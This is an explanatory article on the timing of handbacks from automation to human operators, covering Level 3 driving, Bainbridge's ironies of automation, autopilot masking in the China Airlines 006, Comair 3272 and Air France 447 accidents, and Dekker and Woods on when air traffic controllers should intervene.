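# When an automated system should hand control back to its human operator

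## What it means for a machine to hand control back

Many automated systems can do a task only under certain conditions, and when those conditions end, a person has to take over. For example, a car may be steering itself along a motorway while the driver reads, with roadworks ahead that close the lane and that its software cannot handle. The car has to get the driver's attention and return the steering, and an engineer has to decide in advance how far from the roadworks that should happen. If the car signals early, the driver sees an ordinary stretch of road and no reason to act, and may well go back to reading. If it signals late, the driver has a second or two to spot the closed lane, check the mirror and steer. Designers of autopilots, chemical plants and AI agents also have to decide when the system should hand back control.

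Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, list roadworks, tunnels, merges, poor weather and night-time among the conditions in which UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, does not permit these systems to operate. The industry places cars with such systems at Level 3 of a scale that runs from cruise control (Level 1) to driverless travel anywhere (Level 5). The driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road, while the driver of a Level 3 car may look away until the car signals them to take back control.

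The car industry has not settled whether that return can work. According to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), some executives and experts consider passing control back and forth unworkable or unsafe. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have introduced Level 3 in the United States, halted its programme because the narrow operating conditions limited demand. Ford still plans an eyes-off system for 2028. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027.

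### Supervisory control and the operating limit

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person lets a machine do the work and stands ready to step in. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition, in which people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer does the controlling through its own sensors and actuators. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only processes data for a display or turns broad commands into detailed ones. The name comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary.

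Such a system has at least two levels. An upper computer exchanges commands and information with the person, and one or more lower computers run specific tasks, as the steering and speed controllers do in a car. The person works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier ranked automation on a ten-step scale, from fully manual to fully automatic.

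The person starts an intervention in that cycle. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors. In a handback, the automation starts the transfer of the task to the person. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, sort transfers by who starts them, who has control afterwards and whether they are optional, and call a handback "automation-initiated driver-in-control". Who starts the transfer matters a good deal because the lift operator already knows why the doors must open, whereas the reading driver learns that something is wrong before learning what it is.

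An automated system hands control back because of an operating limit, the boundary of the conditions it can handle. Some limits are at fixed places, such as a tunnel entrance, and a car's map can show them miles ahead. Others depend on events, such as a sudden downpour or an erratic driver in the next lane, and the car may have very little warning.

### Inside and outside the feedback loop

Control, by a person or a machine, works as a feedback loop. The controller compares the desired state, such as being in the middle of the lane, with the measured state, such as being 30 centimetres too far left. It corrects the difference with a slight turn to the right, then measures again, finds the car is still perhaps 10 centimetres off, and corrects by less. This is a loop because the result of each correction is the input to the next. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat,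 Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as three nested loops: steering and speed from moment to moment, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and navigation over minutes to hours.

Merat and colleagues define the driver's position by whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who has given up the controls but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring includes both watching the situation and understanding how it is likely to develop. They treat these positions as regions of a continuum. For instance, a system that steers but lets the driver feel continuous force through the wheel keeps that driver partly in the steering loop.

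The driver who is reading is out of the loop by design, and the disadvantage appears only when the car hands control back. A person who is steering constantly gets information through the eyes, hands and seat, and loses some of it when a machine steers instead. In the 1970s and 1980s, Wickens and Kessel found that pilots outside the loop were slower to detect a change in how the controlled system responded than pilots who had kept manual control, and recovered less well. Merat and colleagues, who summarise that work, are cautious about applying it to cars and call for more research in real-world conditions.

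The type of car also doesn't determine which state the driver is in. Lu and colleagues describe what the driver and automation are doing at a given moment, rather than what they should be doing, so two people in identical cars can be in different states. An on-road study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues supports this. They put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car with dummy controls and a live view of the road, while a hidden human driver played the part of the automation. The assessors knew they did not have to watch the road, but they generally kept watching it. The study is weak evidence of how a commuter would behave in the third month of ownership, however, because the participants were experts on a short trip who had been told to talk aloud about what they observed.

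### The timeline of a handback

A handback ideally proceeds through seven events, separated by six intervals. The times below, in seconds, are illustrative and assume a car heading for the closed lane.

| From | To | Interval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disturbance begins | The machine could detect it | Detection gap | 2 s |
| The machine could detect it | The machine signals | Signalling delay | 3 s |
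| The machine signals | The person looks | Orienting time | 1 s |
| The person looks | The person understands | Comprehension time | 2 s |
| The person understands | The person acts | Action time | 1 s |
| The person acts | The car reaches the operating limit | Remaining margin | 6 s |

In driving research the signal is a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume control. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, here 4 seconds. The time budget runs from the request to the operating limit, here 10 seconds. An engineer has to set the budget without knowing how long this particular driver will take, and so Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, treat it as a sum:

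time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

If the engineer had predicted 5 seconds, the buffer would be 5 seconds. The driver in the example took one second less and so has 6 seconds left.

Better sensors can shorten the detection gap, and the driver largely determines the three intervals after the signal. Only the signalling delay is entirely the designer's choice. A longer delay gives the machine more evidence about whether the trouble is real, but reduces the time budget.

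Real behaviour also doesn't always follow the order in the table, because drivers can act before they understand the scene. Liang and colleagues count an input as deliberate when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than a tenth of its travel. They prefer this to the moment when the hands reach the wheel, because that moment hardly varies between situations and may be mostly reflex. But even a firm turn of the wheel does not prove that the driver has understood the scene. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road tests in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to its normal level.

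The car has to keep driving during the handover. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by TimesLIVE, says this takes at least six seconds and "probably much more". At 130 km/h, the highest speed that Regulation 157 allows, a car travels about 217 metres in six seconds.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why the person at the end of this timeline is in such a bad position. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly covers industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

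The argument starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. As a result, the machine does the easy part of the work, and the operator has an arbitrary set of tasks, including taking over when the machine fails.

Operators lose practice when a system runs automatically. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a novice after taking over. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often, and operators learn how to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault only by trying things and seeing what happens.

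Besides losing practice, the operator loses a current picture of the process. Someone who runs a plant by hand has a set of predictions and provisional decisions about what the process will do next, and these take time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no such picture. Watching the machine all day will not supply it either. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

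When a plant needs a manual takeover, something has probably gone wrong with it, so the operator must take unusual actions and ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. The automation may also have hidden the fault for some time by compensating for it, an effect known as masking. Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

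The paper argues from existing studies and industrial experience rather than a new experiment, but its argument has held up. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, judges the problems still unresolved and points to later accidents that illustrate them. Lu and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supports the general pattern that the more a system automates, the more performance suffers when the automation fails. The steps apply more strongly to some operators than to others. Someone who drives by hand most days keeps their steering skill and lacks only the knowledge of what is on the road at that moment, while a plant operator who rarely touches the controls may lack both the skill to run the plant and the knowledge of its current state.

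Bainbridge also argued that the right response to a failure depends on how quickly it unfolds. If the process can wait for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If there is less time, thoroughly drilled responses may gain some more. A failure that unfolds within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In terms of the timeline, some disturbances leave a time budget shorter than any human takeover time, so changing when the system signals will not help.

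### Informing, asking and letting go

"The moment of handback" covers three separate decisions: when to warn the operator that trouble may be coming, when to ask the operator to act, and when the automation should give up control. An alarm that sounds just as the automation switches off does all three at once, but designers can time them separately.

Information changes what the person attends to but leaves the machine in control. Lu and colleagues call this a transition of monitoring and distinguish it from a transition of control. A driver who reads a message about roadworks two kilometres ahead, looks up and starts to follow the traffic has moved from out of the loop to on the loop, while the car keeps steering. If the road crew has already left, the driver has only glanced up unnecessarily.

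A takeover request demands more, since the driver has to drop the other task and act. Designers can grade these requests by urgency. In the car that Bazilinskyy and colleagues used, an approaching tunnel first triggered an orange, non-urgent request, and a red, urgent one followed only if the participant did not take over. The colour scheme was loosely modelled on Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems.

If the automation releases the controls as soon as it issues the request, nobody is driving during the takeover time. Lu and colleagues do not count this as a driving state, because neither the driver nor the automation is performing the task. Release can also be gradual. Under shared control, the person and the machine act on the controls at the same time, and the machine's share can shrink as the person's grows. In the roadworks example, the decisions could be far apart, with a message two kilometres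 out, a request at about 360 metres (10 seconds at 130 km/h), and release only once the driver is steering.

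## How automation hides a growing problem until it reaches its limit

When an automated system releases the controls, the person takes over whatever correction it was making, which can be hard to see beforehand. An autopilot that keeps an aircraft's wings level may be applying almost no correction or holding the control wheel far over against a strong tendency to roll, and the aircraft flies level either way. Bainbridge described the same masking in process plants.

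### How the correction hides the problem

Engineers call anything that pushes a system away from its desired state a disturbance. On an aircraft this might be a failed engine or ice on a wing. When a disturbance grows slowly, masking unfolds in five steps:

1. The disturbance starts to roll the aircraft to the right, weakly at first.
2. The autopilot measures a slight right bank and turns the control wheel left until the roll stops.
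3. The disturbance grows and the autopilot adds more left wheel. The measured error, here the bank angle, stays close to zero.
4. The wheel reaches the limit of the autopilot's control authority, the largest correction it can apply.
5. The disturbance goes on growing without any further correction, and the aircraft rolls.

The pilots' main instrument shows the bank angle that remains after the autopilot's correction. A growing disturbance is therefore harder to notice with a good autopilot than with a poor one, which would let the aircraft lean a little further as the disturbance grew.

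An invented example shows why a late transfer is abrupt. Suppose the disturbance grows by 1% of the autopilot's control authority every second, and the autopilot matches it exactly for as long as it can. What affects the aircraft is the difference between the two:

uncorrected disturbance = disturbance − correction

For the first 100 seconds, the correction equals the disturbance, and the display shows no error. At 110 seconds, the disturbance is 110% but the correction is still 100%, so 10% goes uncorrected.

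If the autopilot disconnects at 80 seconds, the correction drops from 80% to nothing. The pilot, who has just been looking at level wings, must immediately supply 80% of full control input in the right direction. To estimate the effect of a short delay, assume that an uncorrected disturbance of 100% would roll the aircraft at 20 degrees per second, that a smaller one would roll it proportionally more slowly, and that the pilot takes three seconds to respond.

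| Autopilot disconnects at | Input needed at once | Bank after 3 s without input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10% | 7° |
| 40 s | 40% | 25° |
| 80 s | 80% | 49° |

The pilot reacts equally fast in every row. The later transfer is worse because the autopilot has built up a larger correction, and all of it disappears at once. A pilot who takes over at 80 seconds also has little control left. If the pilot can apply no more input than the autopilot could, just stopping the roll takes about 80% of it, leaving about 20% to level the wings.

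If the autopilot reaches its limit but stays connected, the aircraft starts to roll more gently. With the same numbers, the bank is about 1 degree three seconds after the limit, 10 degrees after ten seconds and 40 degrees after twenty. The pilot has some time to notice, but only if somebody is watching the bank angle.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarizes the authors' studies of airline cockpits and lists a "late or bumpy" transfer of control among the factors that turn a minor problem into an accident. Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover that they have misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the automation's displays, and by then they may have too little time to recover. When the automation masks a growing problem by compensating for it, the aircraft does nothing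 unexpected until the automation can no longer compensate.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. Nearly ten hours into the flight, at 41,000 feet, its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986), uses the flight data recorder to reconstruct what happened next.

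The aircraft had sped up in light turbulence, and an automatic system had throttled back all four engines. At about 10:11:10 it advanced the throttles. Three engines responded, but the outer right engine stayed at low power and stopped about a minute and a half later. The extra thrust on the left tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter uneven thrust with the rudder, but this autopilot did not use the rudder. It controlled roll only with surfaces on the wings, and it could turn the control wheel by no more than about 23 degrees.

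| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In the first 40 seconds of the table, the wheel moved from under a third of the autopilot's limit to almost nine-tenths of it, while the bank angle changed by about one degree. After the wheel reached the limit, the aircraft rolled slowly through level and then faster and faster to the right.

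The captain was watching the airspeed, which had fallen from about 250 knots to 225. At about 10:14:30 the captain switched off the mode that was holding the altitude and used a control on the autopilot panel to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. By then the aircraft was banked at 64 degrees. Over the next three or four seconds the control wheel returned to the centre, removing the remaining left correction. The recorder then shows the wheel turning as far as 59 degrees to the right, in the same direction as the roll.

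The aircraft fell into cloud. Both pilots saw the horizon line on their attitude indicators swing to vertical and thought the instruments had failed. The NTSB concluded that the instruments were working and that the pilots had become spatially disoriented. The aircraft rolled through almost a full circle, pitched down to nearly 70 degrees, and lost large pieces of its tail under forces of up to five times gravity. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and the horizon was visible. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

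Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, tells this story in a few sentences as the first of three case studies. In that version the engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates until it reaches its limit, and the crew then has too little time to find the cause and act before the aircraft goes into a vertical dive. The outline is right, but the recorder and the crew's statements complicate it:

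- The crew already knew about the engine. The flight engineer had reported the failure to the captain and tried to restart the engine.
- The autopilot did not let go at its limit. It held its full correction until shortly before the captain disconnected it, 67 seconds after the wheel had first reached that limit.
- The dive was very steep but not vertical.

The NTSB thought the crew had "more than enough time" to prevent the upset. The same engine had lost power at high altitude on two earlier flights that month, and those crews had restarted it lower down and carried on to their destinations.

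The automation hid how much correction the engine failure required and how little more was available, though it did not hide the failure itself. A signal when the wheel reached its limit would have come 50 seconds before the bank reached 23 degrees. A signal when the wheel reached 20 degrees would have come about half a minute earlier. Either would have given the crew far more time than the few seconds available to the driver approaching the roadworks.

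It is less certain that the captain would have used that time. The captain did not notice the attitude indicator passing 45 degrees of bank, even though it was right beside the airspeed indicator, and might have missed another visual display as well.

The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It found that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". According to the captain's training manual, a pilot should respond to an engine failure by trimming the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. This would have reduced the hidden correction to almost nothing before the handover. The investigators also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning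 in Taipei, but decided that the captain's actions did not support that explanation.

### A turned wheel that nobody noticed

The 747's autopilot moved the same control wheel that the pilots used, so its correction was visible throughout. But the wheel was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan, and nobody had their hands on it to feel it turn. Another of Norman's case studies, drawn from a report that a captain voluntarily submitted to NASA's confidential safety database in 1987, shows that a crew can miss this cue even when nothing else is going wrong in the cockpit.

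Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who looked after the aircraft's systems, noticed from the fuel gauges that the level in tank 3 was falling, even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent the second officer into the cabin to look at the wing through a window. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right, and asked the first officer to disconnect the autopilot and check. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and by then the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

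The autopilot had been slowly turning the wheel to compensate for the lost weight. Any of the three crew members could have seen this, but none did until the fuel gauge reading gave them a reason to look. The pilots then took over smoothly because they chose the moment, suspected an imbalance and were ready for the roll. They also disconnected the autopilot before its correction had grown too large for them to take over comfortably.

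The incident comes from a single voluntary report that was not formally investigated, and it cannot establish how often crews miss a turned wheel. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the original report. The participants decided afterwards that the wheel's position was not a very noticeable cue. Norman concluded that automation should report its growing effort, as a human copilot would.

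### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997 a Comair Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engined turboprop, crashed on its approach to Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. The autopilot had again been compensating for a roll, but this time it stopped on its own. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) traces the problem to ice that began to degrade the aircraft's performance about five minutes before the loss of control.

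The ice was probably a thin, rough layer, at most a quarter of an inch thick, and the pilots may not have been able to see it. It reduced the wings' lift and increased their drag. It also meant that the wings would stall, or abruptly lose lift, at a lower angle of attack, which is the angle at which they meet the air. During those minutes the autopilot was flying the aircraft as it descended, turned and slowed down on air traffic control's instructions. Each of these changes made a gradual loss of performance harder to recognise.

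The final sequence took about 14 seconds. The aircraft was in a left turn, slowing to 150 knots with its flaps retracted, when the bank passed 20 degrees and kept steepening. The autopilot turned the control wheel further and further to the right, against the turn. At 15:54:24 the bank passed 45 degrees and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. In less than two seconds the wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left, and the bank went from 45 degrees to about 140, nearly upside down. The pilots responded within a second.

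The autopilot's disconnection caused much of the roll's violence, because it removed the input opposing the roll and the aircraft rolled over almost at once. In simulator tests after the accident, the NTSB found that pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the angle of attack during most of the roll, even up to the disconnection. The autopilot therefore returned control at the end of the period in which this fairly simple action would have worked.

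Before that, the pilots had only weak cues. The wheel was turned against the direction of the turn, which would have looked odd to anyone studying it. But until about eight seconds before the upset, it had moved by no more than 10 degrees, and the bank had not passed 30 degrees, which is only slightly more than the autopilot would normally command. The captain then pointed out the low airspeed, and both pilots turned their attention to engine power. The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force needed on the wheel and responded in time.

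Alarms with fixed thresholds came too late to help:

- **Stall warning.** A device that shakes the control column was set to operate at an angle of attack of 10 degrees. A clean wing on this aircraft stalls at 18 degrees, which leaves a margin of 8. Wind-tunnel data suggested that a wing with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5 or 6 degrees, below the alarm's threshold. The warning began only after the autopilot had disconnected.
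- **Bank warning.** A spoken alert was set for banks of more than 50 degrees. The autopilot disconnected at 45, and the alert sounded about five seconds later.

Ice had changed the point at which the aircraft would stall, but the stall warning's threshold stayed the same. The bank warning was set to sound at a steeper angle than the one at which the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB recommended a warning that sounds as soon as the bank exceeds the autopilot's maximum command, which on this aircraft was about 25 degrees, with a tolerance of 2.5 degrees. According to the recorded data, that warning would have sounded between 8 and 14 seconds before the autopilot disconnected. The investigators said only that it might have allowed the crew to avoid the upset.

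A similar incident on another EMB-120, Westair Flight 7233, had a better outcome. Its pilots felt the aircraft shudder and disconnected the autopilot before the aircraft reached an unusual attitude. It rolled back and forth several times and lost 600 feet before they recovered. This suggests that disconnecting early helped, but the pilots had also switched on the inflatable boots that break ice off the wings, which may have contributed to the recovery.

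The NTSB named three failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, as the probable cause of the Comair accident, and did not treat masking as the main cause. The FAA had set inadequate certification standards for flight in ice, had not ensured that airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure, and had not required adequate minimum speeds. The crew contributed by flying slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted, and Comair contributed by giving its pilots unclear guidance on minimum speeds.

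According to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a case history of the accident, the type had six icing incidents with roll upsets and loss of speed between 1989 and 1995. The manufacturer then revised its manual to recommend switching on the boots at the first sign of ice. Comair kept its older procedure of waiting for about half an inch of ice, because it feared that inflating the boots early would leave a hollow shell they could not break. Later tests found no evidence of this on the EMB-120.

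Comair's manuals warned that the autopilot could mask changes in handling, and prohibited its use in one severe form of icing. Pilots could follow that rule only if they recognised the icing, and the crew of Flight 3272 probably did not. The NTSB therefore asked for a simpler rule, that pilots of turboprop airliners should fly by hand whenever they activate the anti-ice systems.

Engineers can also make the autopilot disconnect sooner. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes an FAA order for another turboprop, the Mitsubishi MU-2, whose autopilot could keep trimming the nose upwards until the aircraft stalled. The order required a system that disconnects the autopilot before it reaches full nose-up trim, so that the pilot takes over while the aircraft is still flying normally. In the invented table, this is a move from the bottom row towards the top. The pilot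 has less to correct, but will sometimes have to take over when the autopilot could have coped.

### Air France Flight 447

An autopilot can also hand back control abruptly when it has not been masking a growing problem. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Within four and a half minutes it had descended into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, according to AeroSafety World (2012), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation.

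The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) set out the causes of the Air France 447 accident in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The sequence began with a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a backup mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, leaving two copilots at the controls.

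The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected because it lost the data it needed. It had not been holding back a growing roll or a change in trim, so the pilots did not inherit a large accumulated correction as the Comair crew had. They lacked a reliable airspeed and an understanding of what had just happened. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Their control inputs took it outside its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds without prompting a recovery. The Independent's *'Faulty data misled pilot' in 2009 Atlantic Air France crash* reports chief investigator Alain Bouillard as saying that the two pilots never understood that the aircraft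 was in a stall.

The flight director, a cockpit display that shows the pilot what pitch and bank to aim for, may have made this worse. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up and may have been following its commands, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). The evidence is indirect because the flight recorder did not store what the flight director showed, so investigators had to reconstruct it.

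The problem here was that the pilots had little time between the disconnection and the stall to work out what was wrong. Making the autopilot disconnect at a smaller correction would not have given them more time, because no correction was building up. A gauge of how much correction the autopilot was applying could have shown the China Airlines crew that the wheel was at nine-tenths of its limit, but it would have given the Air France crew no advance warning.

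## Why intervening early and intervening late both cause trouble

A person who takes over sooner has more time and usually less to correct, but Dekker and Woods (1999) argue in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* that early intervention has problems of its own, and that a supervisor may have no good moment to step in. They studied air traffic controllers, who decide for themselves when to take control and would mostly take it from pilots rather than from automation. This is not strictly a handback, but the controller, like an engineer who sets an alarm, must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until there is little time left.

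### Controllers as managers of exceptions

An air traffic controller normally directs every aircraft in a sector, the block of airspace that controller is responsible for. In the 1990s, as traffic grew, planners in the United States and Europe proposed letting crews leave the fixed airways and choose their own course, altitude and speed. The American proposal was called free flight. Satellite navigation, data links and an electronic alert zone around each aircraft would help crews keep clear of one another. Controllers would step in only when crews could not resolve a conflict, when the airspace became too crowded, or when safety required some other restriction.

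This is management by exception, an idea from factories. Frederick Taylor, an early theorist of industrial management, wrote in 1911 that a manager should receive condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out the unusually good and bad results. In the 1970s, designers of supervisory control systems gave the assistant's job to a computer. Dekker and Woods point out that the ten-step scale of automation does not explain how the person should decide when to move between steps.

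A 1976 report on the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens, summarised by Dekker and Woods, describes how hard it can be to decide when to intervene. Supervisors of its newly automated plants could see little of what the automation was doing, and the process was so complex that they often could not tell where a malfunction came from. They also knew the automation might already be compensating for a fault, and were unsure how their own correction would combine with it. They frequently did nothing while the fault got worse.

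### An aircraft without a radio

Free flight did not yet exist, so Dekker and Woods could not watch controllers doing the new job. Instead they wrote "future incidents", which placed familiar problems, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, in the proposed airspace. They ran a series of these over more than a year as part of a NASA-funded project.

The incident Dekker and Woods report in detail involved four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline pilot with 32 years and a flight dispatcher with 10. The participants learned the new rules from mocked-up pages of future handbooks, then sat together in front of a static radar picture, drew possible aircraft movements on it and argued about what to do. The researchers set no time limit because they wanted to hear as many developments and solutions as they could.

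The picture showed two crossing streams of traffic. Just after one aircraft's crew announced a climb, its transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, began to transmit the code for a radio failure. The aircraft had also stopped reporting its altitude, and its collision avoidance equipment might have failed. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could already be at 37,000.

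Nobody knew where the aircraft was going. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport. Another expected it to continue to its home base and circle there until its estimated arrival time, though the pilot doubted most crews would do that. A controller suggested asking the airline's dispatchers, who might have engine data showing whether the aircraft was climbing, but that would have required a lot of coordination.

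The participants started with a forceful intervention and worked their way down to weaker ones:

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | One controller cannot suddenly take on so many aircraft, and five miles may be twice the spacing they need |
| Have every crew announce each manoeuvre before making it | A busy controller could not deal with all the messages |
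| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody knows what the aircraft behind them will do, and the controller might steer aircraft together |
| Warn the incoming crews about the silent aircraft | The warning could not tell them where it was heading |

They did not agree on any of these. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything, and another remarked that the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays. But those displays depend on altitude reports, which the silent aircraft was no longer sending.

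### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods blame part of the difficulty on confusing anomalies with exceptions. An anomaly is a deviation in the process, such as two aircraft getting too close. An exception is a judgement that the people or machines in charge are not coping, or soon will not be. The participants recognised the anomaly as soon as they saw the radio failure code, then spent the rest of the session trying to decide whether it was an exception.

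Suppose two aircraft at the same height are ten miles apart and converging. A computer can calculate from their positions and speeds when they will be less than five miles apart. Determining whether this is an exception also requires information that radar does not measure: whether the crews have noticed each other, whether one of them is about to turn, and whether that turn would bring a third aircraft into the conflict.

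In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were trying to find out why a landing gear light had not come on, and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly spiralling down. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) reports that a radar operator saw the altitude falling but made only an ambiguous inquiry, and the aircraft flew into the ground. The radar operator's screen showed the falling altitude as a number, but could not show that the crew were unaware of it.

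Exceptions can be easier to detect when a machine is in charge. On China Airlines Flight 006, the anomaly was the failed engine, and the exception was that the autopilot had almost run out of control authority. A sensor could have detected this exception from the angle of the control wheel. The wheel's angle would have been less informative on the Comair flight, where ice had also brought the wings closer to a stall.

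### When, how broadly and how deeply

A controller who considers stepping in must decide when to do it, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from their crews. Dekker and Woods call the number of aircraft the breadth of the intervention and the amount of authority its depth. Interventions range from shallow, such as a general warning, to deep, such as assigning each aircraft an exact heading and altitude.

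The timing limits the other two choices. In an invented example, 20 aircraft are approaching a possible conflict, and each instruction takes 15 seconds, including the pilot's reply. As time passes, the controller can rule out more aircraft.

| Time until the conflict | Aircraft that may be affected | Time needed to instruct them | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 20 | 5 min | 5 min |
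| 4 min | 6 | 1.5 min | 2.5 min |
| 1 min | 2 | 30 s | 30 s |

An early intervention has to be broad because the controller does not yet know which aircraft are in danger. With ten minutes left, the controller must talk continuously for five minutes and restrict 20 aircraft, 18 of which would have been safe anyway. Their crews may resist because they cannot see the overall traffic situation, and the restrictions slow traffic elsewhere.

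A late intervention has to be narrow because the controller has no time to instruct many aircraft, and deep because the few instructions must resolve the conflict at once. If an aircraft needs 30 seconds to turn or climb out of the way, there is no time in the case shown in the last row of the table to repeat a misheard instruction. Other aircraft nearby would still be choosing their own paths, and the participants generally thought it unwise to mix controlled and free aircraft in the same airspace.

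A late instruction can also conflict with an automatic response that has already begun, much as the steelworks supervisors feared. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing earlier conflict detection, cites the Überlingen mid-air collision as an example of what can happen when a controller's instructions contradict TCAS. Pilots must follow TCAS when the two conflict, so the controller can no longer usefully intervene in the final moments.

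### The double bind

The full argument has five steps:

1. A supervisor who has delegated control needs a good reason to take it back, because doing so restricts traffic and adds work.
2. The reason has to be evidence that the others are not coping, and that evidence builds up only as the situation develops.
3. Meanwhile, time runs out and fewer interventions remain possible.
4. An early intervention is therefore hard to justify, and a late one is hard to carry out.
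5. If a computer decides when to alert the supervisor, its designer has to choose a threshold, and that choice involves the same trade-off.

Dekker and Woods conclude that management by exception puts the controller in a double bind. But the fourth step describes only the two extremes, and there may be a good moment to intervene between them. In the invented example, a controller who acts with four minutes left has to instruct only six aircraft and has time to spare. A controller is in a double bind only if the last chance to act comes before there is sufficient evidence. That may well have been true of the silent aircraft, whose altitude and destination nobody could establish, but it need not be true of every incident.

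Using a computer does not remove the trade-off between intervening early and intervening late. With a low threshold, it flags conflicts too early for the alert to mean much, and it does so without the controller's knowledge of the context. With a high threshold, the controller has to take over when the situation is already deteriorating. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) still listed when and how to trigger a computer's help for controllers among the challenges for designers.

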